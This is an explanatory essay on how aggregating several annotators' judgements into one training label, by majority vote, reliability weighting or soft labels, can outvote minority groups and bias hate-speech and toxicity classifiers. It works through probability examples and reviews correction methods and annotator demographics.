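# Aggregated training labels and the social groups they under-represent: how the bias arises, spreads to classifiers and can be measured

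## How several people's judgements become one label

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, such as emails into spam or not spam, or comments into hateful or harmless. Developers seldom write the sorting rules by hand. They collect examples, pay people to label them, and let the program adjust itself until its answers match the labels. These people are called annotators, or raters in some studies. Because annotators make mistakes and disagree, developers usually ask several of them about each item, then reduce their answers to one aggregated label, which is treated as correct when training the classifier.

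Aggregation can leave out the judgement of a social group whose members are few among the annotators or read certain items differently from everyone else. A classifier trained on the aggregated labels then learns the others' view. Much of the research concerns hate speech, toxicity and sentiment, where a reader's background can change how they understand a sentence.

### One comment, from the annotators to the threshold

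A comment under a news story about a Roma family who have bought a house might read, "There goes the neighbourhood." A company that wants to hide hateful comments might put it into a dataset with thousands of others and allow two labels, hateful and not hateful.

Many dataset builders find annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for very small paid jobs. *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) describes how the customer posts a form, sets the pay and the number of separate accounts that must complete each form, and may require a short test first. Workers are identified only by an account number and choose their own jobs. The annotator pool, meaning everyone who labels anything in the dataset, is therefore roughly whoever chose to take the job. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) reports, using 2016 figures,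 that American workers on the platform are disproportionately white and young. It adds that customers often set no limit on how much one person may label, so a few people can supply most of a dataset's labels.

The company then writes instructions that ask whether the comment is hateful and give a one-sentence definition. They leave out the news story above the comment. Omitting such context is ordinary practice, but context changes answers. For instance, annotators judge hate speech differently when they know the author's probable race or dialect.

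Of the five workers who label this comment, three choose "not hateful" and two choose "hateful". The reason for the split is hard to know. One of the two may have clicked at random; *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a finding that annotators answer inconsistently around 25% of the time. All five may have been guessing because the definition was thin. Or one of the two may be Roma and may have heard a neighbour say the same sentence. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (Sirotkina, 2026), a study of how Americans judge political images, lists four sources of disagreement that better design can reduce: overlapping categories, poor material, badly designed tasks and annotators of uneven competence. But redesign does not remove differences in judgement that follow social identity. Sirotkina also warns that a single item often mixes the two kinds of disagreement. The five votes alone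 don't show how much of each is present here.

The company counts the votes and records "not hateful". Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) observe in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* that builders usually publish only this aggregated label, so in most datasets the two dissenting votes are lost. An aggregated label that gives only one category is called a hard label. Some builders publish a soft label, which gives the share of the panel that chose each category, here 60% and 40%. Others release each annotator's answers under an anonymous number, and some recent datasets also include the annotators' gender, race or age.

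In training, the program guesses a label for the comment and adjusts its internal numbers to bring the guess closer to "not hateful". A comment that divided the panel three to two counts as much as one on which all five agreed. Sirotkina points out that replacing the single label with the vote shares takes a one-line change to the code, and attributes the habit of using single labels to annotation platforms that developed around single-label output.

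The finished classifier gives each new comment a score, say between 0 and 1, and the company removes comments that score above a threshold it chooses, such as 0.7. The next comment that says "There goes the neighbourhood" will probably score below the threshold and stay up.

### The rules for reaching one label, and why people adopted them

Majority vote, the most common rule, keeps the label that most annotators chose. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile suggest in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* that it is common partly because it is the fastest and cheapest. Averaging suits ratings on a scale. If five people score a comment's offensiveness as 1, 1, 2, 5 and 5, the label becomes 2.8, which none of them gave and which hides the fact that two of them found the comment very offensive. In adjudication, an expert, often one of the study's authors, decides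 the disputed items.

Reliability weighting gives more weight to annotators who seem more accurate. The classic method, which Dawid and Skene (1979) devised for medical records, treats the right answers as unknown. It alternates between estimating those answers and estimating each annotator's error rates until the estimates stop changing.

In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter give an example in which weighting annotators by their estimated error rates overturns the majority vote. Two annotators choose category 1 and one chooses category 2, but category 2 is the right answer for 80% of all items, and the annotator who chose it has the best record of the three. The method puts the probability of category 1 at 0.11. Weighting can therefore select a label that only a minority of the panel chose, but it can also make such a label even less likely to be selected.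 The method estimates error rates by comparing each annotator's labels with the labels it infers to be correct, and those depend largely on what most annotators chose. If Roma annotators regularly flag comments that most others pass, the method will tend to treat the extra flags as errors and discount them.

Aggregation caught on for a good reason. In one of the tasks that Snow and colleagues ran, workers read passages containing the word "president" and decided whether it meant the head of a company, of a foreign country or of the United States. Ten workers judged each of 177 passages. Their majority vote differed from the experts' label once, and on inspection the experts' label was wrong. In another task workers rated the emotions in headlines, and on average the pooled ratings of four of them matched the quality of one expert's, at a total price of two dollars for 7,000 ratings. (For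 fear, even ten workers fell slightly short of one expert.)

The gain depends on the question having a right answer and on people's errors pointing in different directions, so that they cancel out. "President" has a right answer in each passage. If two people out of five read "There goes the neighbourhood" as hostile because they know it as a hostile phrase, their judgement is not a careless error, but the majority vote still removes it.

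### Who wrote it, whom it targets, who labelled it

Studies of bias in labels often refer to "the group" without saying which group they mean. An item has an author and may describe particular people, here the family in the news story. It may also have a target group, the social group it is about or may harm, here Roma people in general. Its annotators may belong to the author's group, the target group or neither, so a dataset can contain thousands of comments about Roma people but no judgements by Roma annotators.

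The difference between a post's author, its annotators and the group it targets is clearest with dialect. A Black American may write a post in African American English that targets nobody. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) explains that some derogatory words have gained other meanings inside the communities they once insulted, and that annotators who do not know the dialect may mark such posts as offensive. The annotators' ignorance then harms the author's group, although the post has no target group. A result about authors therefore cannot substitute for a result about annotators, even when both are reported under "race".

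A group can be under-represented in the labels because its members are scarce in the pool, so that few panels include any of them, or because its members are present but outvoted. Fleisig and colleagues note that small panels make the first problem worse, since an item is then less likely to reach anyone with the relevant background. Better recruitment fixes the first problem but does much less for the second, because a group that makes up a tenth of the population, and after careful recruitment a tenth of the pool, still rarely fills three seats out of five. Fleisig and colleagues make the general point that majority voting always discards the unpopular ratings, which pushes the result further from the population's average opinion. In one sentiment dataset, Prabhakaran and colleagues found that aggregated labels matched white annotators' judgements more closely than Black annotators'.

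A minority label does not necessarily reflect the view of a minority group. It may come from a tired member of the majority group. In a study that Cabitza and colleagues recount, 13 radiologists each diagnosed 427 images, and none of them agreed with the majority diagnosis in more than 89% of cases. All of them therefore cast minority labels, possibly for reasons unrelated to social identity. Members of a social group also disagree among themselves, and Xu and Jurgens caution against predicting an individual's labels from group averages. Fleisig and colleagues report that race helps to predict disagreement about hate speech, while gender and education do not. Showing that aggregation under-represents a group requires a pattern across many items and many annotators, rather than a single split panel.

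### Problems that look similar

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, describe two hypothetical engineers. One builds a smile detector that misses women's smiles, then improves it by collecting more pictures of women. The other builds a system that predicts which job candidates are suitable, using ratings that people gave earlier candidates, and it marks women down. Collecting more examples of women doesn't help, because the new examples carry the same kind of ratings.

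The smile detector had too few examples of a group, which Suresh and Guttag call representation bias, and more data can fix that. Aggregated labels that leave a group out are like the job ratings, because the labels themselves are flawed and collecting more of them in the same way repeats the flaw.

A badly chosen target variable is a different fault again. Li and colleagues cite an American system that was meant to find patients with the greatest health needs and used past health spending as the label. Hospitals had recorded the spending correctly. But Black patients had poorer access to care, so less money went on them at the same level of illness, and the system ranked healthier white patients above sicker Black ones. No panel voted on anything there. Li and colleagues keep this error, which they call a construct gap, apart from human labelling bias, and put both under a general definition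 of label bias. Write Y* for the label one really wants, Ỹ for the label on record and G for the group. Label bias exists when, for some group g,

P(Y* = Ỹ | G = g) ≠ P(Y* = Ỹ | G ≠ g),

that is, when the recorded label is right more often for one group than for others. In their examples G is the group of the person the item concerns; the annotators' own group does not enter the formula. The definition also presupposes a Y*. For health needs that is reasonable enough. For "hateful", people dispute what Y* is, and much of the argument about aggregation is really about that.

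Suresh and Guttag use "aggregation bias" to mean fitting one model to groups that need different ones, which is unrelated to combining votes into a label. Their example is HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to monitor diabetes. Its levels differ in complex ways across ethnic groups and between the sexes, so a single model that predicts complications from it may serve no group well, even with perfect labels and equal numbers of patients from every group.

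### Two harms and two measures

The bias can do harm in two main ways. A classifier may wrongly flag a group's own speech, so that harmless posts disappear and their authors lose their audience. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which posts in African American English were up to twice as likely as others to be labelled "offensive". A classifier may also fail to protect a group from abuse because the people who recognised the abuse were outvoted. The Roma family's comment is an example. One classifier can do both to the same group.

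Researchers measure such differences as gaps between groups. The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups in the share of items that receive a certain label. The false positive gap is the difference in how often the classifier flags harmless items. Suppose a classifier screens 200 posts by authors from each of two groups, and 40 in each set are harmful.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
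|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts flagged (of 40) | 36 | 36 | |
| Harmless posts flagged (of 160) | 32 | 8 | |
| Share of all posts flagged | 34% | 22% | 12 points (demographic parity gap) |
| Share of harmless posts flagged | 20% | 5% | 15 points (false positive gap) |

The demographic parity gap needs only a count of flags, but a gap doesn't necessarily show bias, because one group's posts may really contain more abuse. The false positive gap avoids this problem by counting only flags on harmless posts, though someone must decide which posts are harmless, and that decision usually comes from aggregated labels. Suppose the panels had mistaken 24 of group A's 32 wrongly flagged posts for harmful ones. Group A would then appear to have 136 harmless posts, 8 of them flagged, a rate of about 6%. The false positive gap would fall from 15 points to 1, even though the classifier had not changed.

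Li and colleagues produced an effect of this kind with 1,471 real Twitter posts, each labelled by about ten workers. For each post, they kept only the label from the worker with the largest bias against African American English. As they added training examples, the difference in accuracy between posts in that dialect and other posts shrank towards zero when measured against these labels, but grew when measured against a more careful set. The design is a deliberate worst case, and the careful labels were themselves majority votes by three or more workers who were instructed to consider context.

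Neither measure in the table captures missed abuse. Measuring it requires sorting posts by target group and comparing how much of the abuse against each group is missed.

### One standard or several

Cabitza and colleagues use the term perspectivism for the view that disagreement can be informative and that dataset builders should stop routinely removing it. In weak perspectivism, builders collect many judgements from varied people but still reduce them to one label, while in strong perspectivism they keep all the judgements through training and evaluation. Cabitza and colleagues argue for perspectivism on grounds of accuracy, because a model can learn from how people split on ambiguous items, and fairness, because a single label presents the majority group's opinion as objective. They concede that the approach costs more, fits standard methods badly and leaves no agreed answer to test a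 model against. Sirotkina limits it to evaluative questions, such as tone or toxicity, and considers one label suitable for factual ones, such as whether a bill passed.

The opposing view is that a classifier in use needs one standard. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) accept that people hold different valid beliefs about hate speech, and they think surveys of those beliefs are useful. But a social media company must apply its content policy to everyone alike, so they argue that it should write the policy into detailed guidelines and ask annotators to set their own opinions aside. They call this approach prescriptive.

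Röttger and colleagues tested whether annotators can do this. Three groups of twenty people labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" with full guidelines, and the third answered that same question with only a short definition. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.20 for the first group, 0.78 for the second and 0.15 for the third. A short definition, which is all the company's five workers had, produced no more agreement than asking for personal feelings. The experiment is small, and high agreement shows only that people followed the rule. Whether the rule is fair depends on who wrote it, and Röttger and colleagues warn that guidelines may disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in writing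 them.

Valette (2024) raises a different objection in *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, arguing that perspectivism mistakes sincerity for truth. On this view, an annotator's honest reaction is a fact about the annotator, and it may be due more to fatigue and poorly paid, repetitive work than to culture. This is a fair reason not to treat every disagreement among annotators as a difference in perspective, but it doesn't justify majority voting, which counts answers affected by the same fatigue.

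The two camps partly agree. Röttger and colleagues object as much as the perspectivists do to the usual practice, in which dataset builders give loose instructions, collect personal opinions and take a majority vote. They say the resulting labels neither record the range of beliefs nor apply one belief consistently. Fleisig and colleagues, who favour keeping disagreement, accept that many systems must still give one answer, and ask developers to state whose judgement should count for a given task and why. If a written policy counted complaints about an ethnic group moving in as hateful, most of the panel would probably flag the comment about the Roma family. A perspectivist dataset would keep the two votes on record, and the company would still have to decide whether two out of five is enough to hide a comment.

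## What the arithmetic of voting predicts

Probability partly determines how much of a small group's judgement survives a vote. If we know how large the group is, and how often its members and everyone else would call a comment harmful, we can calculate how often a panel will call it harmful and what a classifier will learn from the panels' labels. The two examples below use invented figures and assume that each panel is drawn at random from a large pool and that annotators vote independently.

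### A group that makes up 13% of the pool

Suppose a social group makes up 13% of the pool. Of its members, 80% find a certain comment harmful; of everyone else, 30% do. The probability that a randomly chosen annotator says "harmful" is then

0.13 × 0.80 + 0.87 × 0.30 = 0.365.

Under majority vote, a panel of five labels the comment harmful when at least three annotators say so. Adding the probabilities of three, four and five such votes gives

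10 × 0.365³ × 0.635² + 5 × 0.365⁴ × 0.635 + 0.365⁵ ≈ 0.26,

where 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways to pick the three or four annotators who vote "harmful". So 36.5% of the pool finds the comment harmful, but only about 26% of panels label it that way. A majority vote pushes any share below one half further down, and larger panels push harder. With three annotators the figure is 30%, and with fifteen it is 14%.

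Group members rarely have the numbers to decide the label themselves:

| Group members on the panel | Share of panels | Chance that the panel says "harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 16% |
| One | 37.2% | 30% |
| Two | 11.1% | 49% |
| Three or more | 1.8% | 73% |

Half of all panels contain nobody from the group, and under 2% have a majority from it. Even a panel with two group members, which gives the group three times its share of the pool, is slightly more likely than not to call the comment harmless. Both members will usually say "harmful", but a majority also requires at least one of the other three annotators to say so.

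### What the classifier's threshold removes

Now suppose the dataset contains thousands of comments so similar to this one that the classifier cannot tell them apart. Panels have labelled 26% of them harmful and 74% harmless. The classifier must give them all the same score s, and the usual training rule, called cross-entropy, charges it an average penalty of

−[0.26 × ln s + 0.74 × ln(1 − s)].

This penalty is smallest at s = 0.26, so training moves the score there. If the company removes comments that score above 0.5, it removes none of these comments, although four in five members of the group find them harmful.

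The vote had already cut the comment's chance of a "harmful" label from 36.5% to 26%. The threshold cuts it from 26% to zero. Human moderators working in panels of five would at least have caught a quarter of the copies, because some panels happen to include the right people. The classifier averages that luck away. (In practice a classifier's scores scatter, so a few copies would cross the line; how closely trained models follow the arithmetic is a question for experiments.)

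Because of the threshold, better recruitment can also leave the classifier's output unchanged. If the company doubled the group's share of the pool to 26%, a random annotator would say "harmful" with probability 0.43 and 37% of panels would label the comment harmful, but the classifier would still flag no copies. It would flag every copy once the group's share rose above 40%, because at 40% the probability that a random annotator says "harmful" is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5.

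Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would catch these comments. But because a score of 0.26 doesn't show who objected, the lower threshold would also catch every other comment with a similar score, including ones that about 37% of the annotators in every group found mildly rude.

### How voting widens a gap between authors

In the second example the annotators all behave alike, and the difference lies in whose posts they judge. Every annotator flags 60% of group A's posts and 40% of group B's, a demographic parity gap of 20 points. Majority voting widens it:

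| Panel size | Group A's posts flagged | Group B's posts flagged | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 20.0 |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% | 29.6 |
| 5 | 68.3% | 31.7% | 36.5 |
| 15 | 78.7% | 21.3% | 57.4 |

Majority voting raises group A's rate because it starts above one half, and lowers group B's because it starts below. Adding annotators, the standard remedy for unreliable labels, widens the gap between the groups, which would reach about 96 percentage points with 101 annotators.

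The example depends partly on the two rates lying on either side of one half, which may not be true of real data. If annotators flagged 30% of group A's posts and 10% of group B's, a majority of five would flag 16.3% and 0.9%. The gap would shrink from 20 points to about 15, but the ratio between the rates would rise from 3 to 19. Genuine abuse is rare on most platforms, so a dataset of ordinary posts may look more like this case, and a report that gives only the gap in points would miss the increase in the ratio.

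The other feature is that annotators disagree about every post. If they all agreed on which 60% of group A's posts to flag, every panel would be unanimous and the gap would stay at 20 points at any panel size. Voting amplifies only the part of a gap that comes from posts annotators disagree about.

### The theorems on majority vote's gap

In *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) generalize the second example. Their groups are groups of items, such as posts by Black and by non-Black authors. The theorems don't include the annotators' backgrounds, so they apply directly to the 60-and-40 case and only indirectly to the group that makes up 13% of the pool.

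They begin with a model of skill. Each item has a true label Y, which is 0 or 1, some features x, and a group a. The skill of annotator r is the probability of giving the true label:

p_r(a, x) = P(annotator r answers y | Y = y, X = x, A = a).

An annotator's skill may differ between groups, so one person can be right about 90% of group B's posts and only 60% of group A's. But for a given kind of item, skill is assumed to be the same whether the true label is "harmful" or "harmless". This assumption excludes an annotator who wrongly flags harmless posts in an unfamiliar dialect but never misses an abusive one, which is the error that research on African American English describes.

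For small panels they prove an upper limit on the gap that majority vote can produce. Let Δ_r be annotator r's own demographic parity gap and l_r the rate at which annotator r flags one group's posts. With R annotators,

gap of the majority vote ≤ (0.4688 / √V) × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_R),

where V is the sum of l_r(1 − l_r) over the panel, taken for whichever group gives the smaller total. In the 60-and-40 example the limit is 43 points for a panel of five and 74 for a panel of fifteen, against true gaps of 36.5 and 57.4.

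The proof uses the fact that one annotator's vote changes the result only if the others split evenly. As the panel size R grows, the chance of an even split falls roughly as 1/√R, while the number of annotators who bring the same bias rises as R. Multiplying the two gives an upper limit that grows as √R until it reaches 100 points. Singer and colleagues conclude that majority vote in small panels accumulates bias instead of filtering it out. The upper limit alone can't show this, because it gives only the worst possible case, but the worked example shows that a panel can come fairly close to it.

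For large panels their result sounds much more reassuring. The probability that the aggregated label is wrong falls exponentially with the number of annotators, and so does the distance between the gap in the aggregated labels and the gap in the true labels:

|gap in aggregated labels − gap in true labels| ≤ the sum, over both groups, of the average of e^(−R·K).

K measures how much information the panel's votes carry. When all annotators have the same skill p, e^(−K) equals 2√(p(1 − p)), which is 0.6 for a skill of 0.9 and about 0.92 for a skill of 0.7. Suppose annotators are right about 90% of group B's posts and 70% of group A's. With a panel of five, the aggregated gap is then guaranteed only to be within 72 points of the true one, which is almost useless. The margin falls to 27 points with fifteen annotators and to about 1 point with fifty, but few datasets have that many per item.

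Convergence also requires enough competent annotators. Let g be the share of annotators whose skill is at least ½ + ε, and b the share who do worse than chance but are still right with probability at least C. Majority vote converges if

g(1 + 2ε) + 2Cb > 1

as the panel grows. Dividing by two makes the meaning plainer: the average skill that one can guarantee across the panel must exceed one half, counting everyone outside these two sets as always wrong. If the worst annotators may be wrong every time (C = 0), the competent must make up more than 1/(1 + 2ε) of the panel. That is 56% when the competent are right nine times in ten, 71% when they are right seven times in ten, and 91% when they are right only 55% of the time.

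An ideal Bayesian vote, which weights each annotator by known skill, requires only that annotators continue to be better or worse than a coin flip, since someone who is reliably wrong is as informative as someone who is reliably right. In simulations by Singer and colleagues in which most annotators were right less than half the time, the Bayesian vote converged on the true gap and majority vote did not.

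### Convergence to whose truth?

These results assume that every item has one true label. If the comment that divides the 13% from the 87% is truly harmful, the group's members have a skill of 0.8 and everyone else 0.3, so the average is 0.365 and the condition fails. If it is truly harmless, the skills are 0.2 and 0.7, so the average is 0.635 and the condition holds. Annotators vote the same way in both cases, and the larger the panel, the more likely it is to choose "harmless". The theorem therefore guarantees convergence to the truth on this comment only if we assume that the larger group is right.

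The 60-and-40 example has the same ambiguity. A gap that approaches 100 points could mean that annotators with a skill of 0.6 are correctly finding that all of group A's posts are harmful and none of group B's are. It could also mean that all the posts are harmless and most annotators are wrong about group A's. The votes would look the same in both cases.

When groups apply different standards to the same comment, a larger panel doesn't protect the smaller group. A small panel sometimes sides with that group by chance, and a larger one does so less often. This is why the comment's chance of a "harmful" label fell from 26% with five annotators to 14% with fifteen.

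The theorems also assume that annotators err independently once the true label, the item's features and its group are fixed. In *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, a review of aggregation methods, Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) call this a relatively strong assumption, since annotators with similar training may answer alike. Shared errors don't cancel, so fifty annotators who learned from the same examples may provide only a handful of separate opinions. The review describes a method that sorts annotators into clusters by how their answers correlate, estimates one collective answer for each cluster, and then combines the clusters' answers. In a simulation with 80 annotators in four clusters, this method outperformed methods that ignored the clustering. It still assumes one true label and models a cluster's departures from it as "collective confusion".

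### FairCrowd

Singer and colleagues accept that the true labels may themselves differ between groups in ways a developer wants to limit. They therefore offer a correction, FairCrowd, that works on the output of any aggregation rule. It starts from the estimated probability that each item is harmful, which for majority vote is simply the share of the panel that said so. Instead of flagging every item above one half, it sets a separate cutoff for each group:

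½ + β/(2π₁) for one group and ½ − β/(2π₀) for the other.

Here π₁ and π₀ are the two groups' shares of the items. The developer chooses the largest acceptable gap, and the algorithm finds the β that keeps the gap within that limit with the fewest errors. If the estimated probabilities are correct, no other rule within that limit makes fewer errors.

In the 60-and-40 example with a panel of five, equal numbers of posts from each group and a limit of 5 points, the cutoffs become 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B. Posts by group A with four or five votes stay flagged. Those with exactly three votes sit on the cutoff, and FairCrowd flags about 9% of them at random, because five votes can produce only six different shares, too few to hit the limit exactly. After this step, 36.7% of group A's posts and 31.7% of group B's carry a flag. But two posts by group A with the same votes may now get different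 labels, and a three-to-two vote always flags a post by group B but seldom flags one by group A.

Whether this is fair depends on why the gap exists. Singer and colleagues themselves give the example of an annotator who flags 80% of one kind of post and 20% of another, whoever wrote them. The first kind makes up three quarters of one group's posts and one quarter of the other's, so the annotator still shows a gap of 30 points. Closing that gap means judging the same content differently depending on who wrote it.

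FairCrowd was tested on simulated votes and three real datasets: reoffending among defendants in Florida, toxic comments, and hate speech. The main comparison was with an earlier correction that flips labels until the groups match. FairCrowd kept a higher F1 score, which reflects both missed items and false alarms, on the simulated votes, the defendants and the toxic comments. Its lead was largest when the permitted gap between groups was small. On the hate speech data, where results varied more between test samples, it was only competitive. Tighter limits on the gap usually lowered the F1 score, though it barely changed for majority vote on the defendants. FairCrowd takes under two seconds, while a third method, which builds fairness into the aggregation, had not finished after 30 hours on the two larger datasets.

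FairCrowd corrects for the group an item is about, so it would not change whose votes count for the comment on which the 13% and the 87% disagree.

### Why reliability weighting can punish dissent

Weighting annotators by estimated reliability works well when questions have right answers. Ibrahim and colleagues compile error rates for three sets of Mechanical Turk labels with known answers. Majority vote was wrong on 34.9%, 21.3% and 10.3% of items, and Dawid and Skene's weighting method was wrong on 30.0%, 12.0% and 7.3%.

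Dawid and Skene's method estimates a confusion matrix for each annotator, a table of the probability of each answer given each true label. *CROWDLAB* (2022) describes the conventional score for an annotator as the average of the probabilities of matching the true label. Annotators from a group that consistently disagrees with the majority score badly, because the inferred labels mostly follow the majority.

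Suppose all annotators flag 95% of the comments that the method has inferred to be harmful. Of those it has inferred to be harmless, most annotators flag 10%, but members of one group flag 40% because they recognise abuse that others miss. A "harmful" vote then multiplies the odds that the comment is harmful by 0.95/0.10 = 9.5 if it comes from someone outside the group, and by 0.95/0.40 ≈ 2.4 if it comes from a member. A "harmless" vote from someone outside the group divides the odds by 0.90/0.05 = 18.

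If three members on a panel say "harmful" and two outsiders say "harmless", even starting odds become 2.375³/18² ≈ 0.04. The method therefore puts the probability of "harmful" at 4%, whereas majority vote would have chosen "harmful". If the method had weighted the members' votes like the outsiders', the probability would have been 73%. Weighting can therefore overturn one of the few votes a group wins.

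In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 annotators, four fifths from a majority group and one fifth from a minority, with five of them labelling each of 500 items. They varied how many items divided the two groups and how often annotators answered at random. Majority vote, Dawid and Skene's method and three of its relatives recovered the majority's opinions well throughout, but their accuracy on the minority's opinions fell steadily as more items divided the groups. Estimates of individual competence also became less accurate, and those from MACE, a widely used relative of Dawid and Skene's method, had a correlation of 0.58 with the annotators' true competence. Ivey and colleagues warn that developers could mistake good annotators for bad ones.

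Their own method, NUTMEG, still estimates how reliable annotators are but infers a separate true label for each group, so it compares annotators only with others from their group. Its reliability estimates reached a correlation of 0.81, and it recovered most of the minority's opinions. It was still less accurate for the minority than for the majority, largely because items had too few minority annotators. If the minority makes up a fifth of the pool and each item gets five annotators, about a third of items will have no minority annotator. The simulation also favours NUTMEG because everyone in a simulated group who isn't answering at random holds the same opinion, as the method assumes, while opinions within real groups are less uniform.

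Reliability weighting has a further effect, which concerns certainty. Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Voter Attribute Bias for Fair Opinion Aggregation*, take ten annotators, each right 90% of the time, who split six to four. Dawid and Skene's method gives the larger side a probability of

0.9⁶ × 0.1⁴ / (0.9⁶ × 0.1⁴ + 0.9⁴ × 0.1⁶) ≈ 0.988.

The calculation is correct if one side must be mistaken, because six errors among ten good annotators are much less likely than four. It is badly wrong as a description of opinion, since four people in ten disagreed. In a simulation where the aim was to recover the share of opinion on each side, plain vote counting was off by 0.021 on average and Dawid and Skene's method by 0.414. Ueda and colleagues modified Dawid and Skene's method to let the true answer be a share instead of a single category, and the modified version's average error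 was 0.016.

### What soft labels keep and lose

A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each option. For the comment that 36.5% of the pool finds harmful, soft labels average 0.365 across many similar comments, so a classifier trained on them would learn that figure instead of the 0.26 it would learn from majority votes. Soft labels therefore avoid the loss caused by voting, but the company would still remove none of these comments, because 0.365 is also below the 0.5 threshold.

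Soft labels also don't record who cast each vote. The comment that upsets 80% of a small group and 30% of everyone else gets the same average label as one that upsets 36.5% of every group. To treat the two comments differently, a developer would need the separate votes and some information about who cast them.

A soft label from five annotators is also a rough estimate. It can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, and for this comment about one panel in ten would record 0. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) used 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people for whether one sentence follows from the other. Training on about ten labels per pair achieved most of the possible improvement in matching the overall split. Learning which pairs divided people required 20 to 50 labels per pair. Kohli expects the exact numbers to differ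 for other tasks, but these are well above the usual three or five.

### Reweighting votes by the annotators' group

If the records show each annotator's group, a developer can adjust for a lopsided panel much as pollsters adjust for a lopsided sample. Ueda and colleagues first choose an ideal population, for instance one with equal numbers from two groups. They then give every vote the weight

(the group's share of the ideal population) / (the group's share of this panel).

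The weighted share of "harmful" votes becomes the soft label, which is provably unbiased. If each group has its own true rate of saying "harmful", the label matches, on average, the one an ideal panel would give, whatever the make-up of the panels that voted.

For the comment that divides the 13% from the 87%, an ideal that weights the two groups equally gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. That is above the threshold, and a classifier that learned it would flag every copy. An ideal that mirrors the pool gives 0.365 again, which is below the threshold. The proof holds for any ideal, so it doesn't determine which one to use, even though that choice decides whether the comment stays up.

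Reweighting also makes the label depend heavily on very few people. On a panel with one group member, the equal-halves ideal gives that person a weight of 2.5 and each of the other four a weight of 0.625. If the member and one other annotator say "harmful", the label rises from 0.4 to 0.625. A careless click by the member would count for half the result. When a panel has no member, as happens half the time in the example, there is no vote to reweight. The method needs at least one annotator from each group on every item, which random assignment doesn't guarantee.

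Ueda and colleagues tried two alternatives. One aggregates each group's votes separately and averages the two results in the ideal proportions. The other uses GroupAnno, a model from *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2021) that splits each annotator's error pattern into a personal part and a part shared with the group. GroupAnno was designed to infer a single true label more accurately by correcting for group tendencies, and it did so in simulations. It made almost no difference when used to balance two groups' opinions.

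They also ran a test closer to real data, using answers from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should save in an emergency. They took 18,528 choices between male and female characters, half of them made by women. Men and women answered alike, so the researchers added a bias by making a growing share of voters save their own sex. Then they halved the number of female voters and checked which method came closest to the original, balanced result. Reweighted voting had the smallest error at every level of bias. Separate aggregation with their modified version of Dawid and Skene's method came second, but in a fully simulated test it did better than reweighting once there were 150 or more tasks.

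The conditions favored reweighting because the target was itself a balanced vote, each task had about 57 labels before the cut, and there were only two groups. A developer balancing race, gender and age at once would have many more cells to fill, and a panel of five would leave most of them empty.

*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) reports that some of the polarisation among annotators cannot be traced to any possible grouping of them, known or unknown. Reweighting annotators by race, gender or any other recorded trait would not correct for that part of the disagreement.

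## Which groups existing annotation records show to be outvoted

To find out which groups are outvoted on real annotation panels, researchers need datasets that include each annotator's answers and background, but few datasets include both.

### Who does the labelling

No survey covers all annotators, so what we know about them comes from surveys of single platforms or datasets. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) cites 2018 figures for Mechanical Turk, where 75% of workers were in the United States and 16% in India, with about as many men as women. *Looks Can be Deceiving* (2026) cites research in which 54% of the platform's workers were between 21 and 35 and 55% had no bachelor's degree.

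Companies that label data for chatbot developers seem to draw on a more educated crowd. In a survey described in Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), 84% of 914 Americans who work on Outlier, a platform run by the data-labelling company Scale AI, held at least a bachelor's degree, double the share in the American workforce. Scale AI hosts the report and has an interest in a flattering picture. AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and the campaign group TechEquity have the opposite interest. Their report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, draws on 160 American data workers who responded in 2025 to posts on social media and in worker networks.

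Two other works each describe the make-up of a single annotator pool. In *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026), people rated how warm or competent sentences made someone seem. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) describes the workers who compared chatbot answers for the AI company Anthropic in 2022, about 80% of whom were 45 or younger.

| Pool | White | Black | Asian | Hispanic | Women |
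|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier workers (Oxford Economics) | about two thirds | 13% | 14% | 9% | 58% |
| US data workers (AWU-CWA and TechEquity) | 80% | 8% | 9% | 10% | 52% |
| Raters of warmth and competence (*Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text*) | 74% | 8% | 8% | not listed | 44% |
| Raters of Anthropic's chatbot answers (*Decoding Alignment*) | 68% | not listed | not listed | not listed | about half |

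Hispanic people make up about a fifth of the American population, but at most a tenth of the workers in each of the two surveys that counted them. Black workers' share is close to their share of the population in one survey and well below it in the other. I wouldn't read much into a few percentage points either way, since both surveys reached only people who chose to answer. Still, small differences in share matter on small panels. When a group makes up 13% of the pool, half of random five-person panels include nobody from it, and at 8%, two thirds include nobody.

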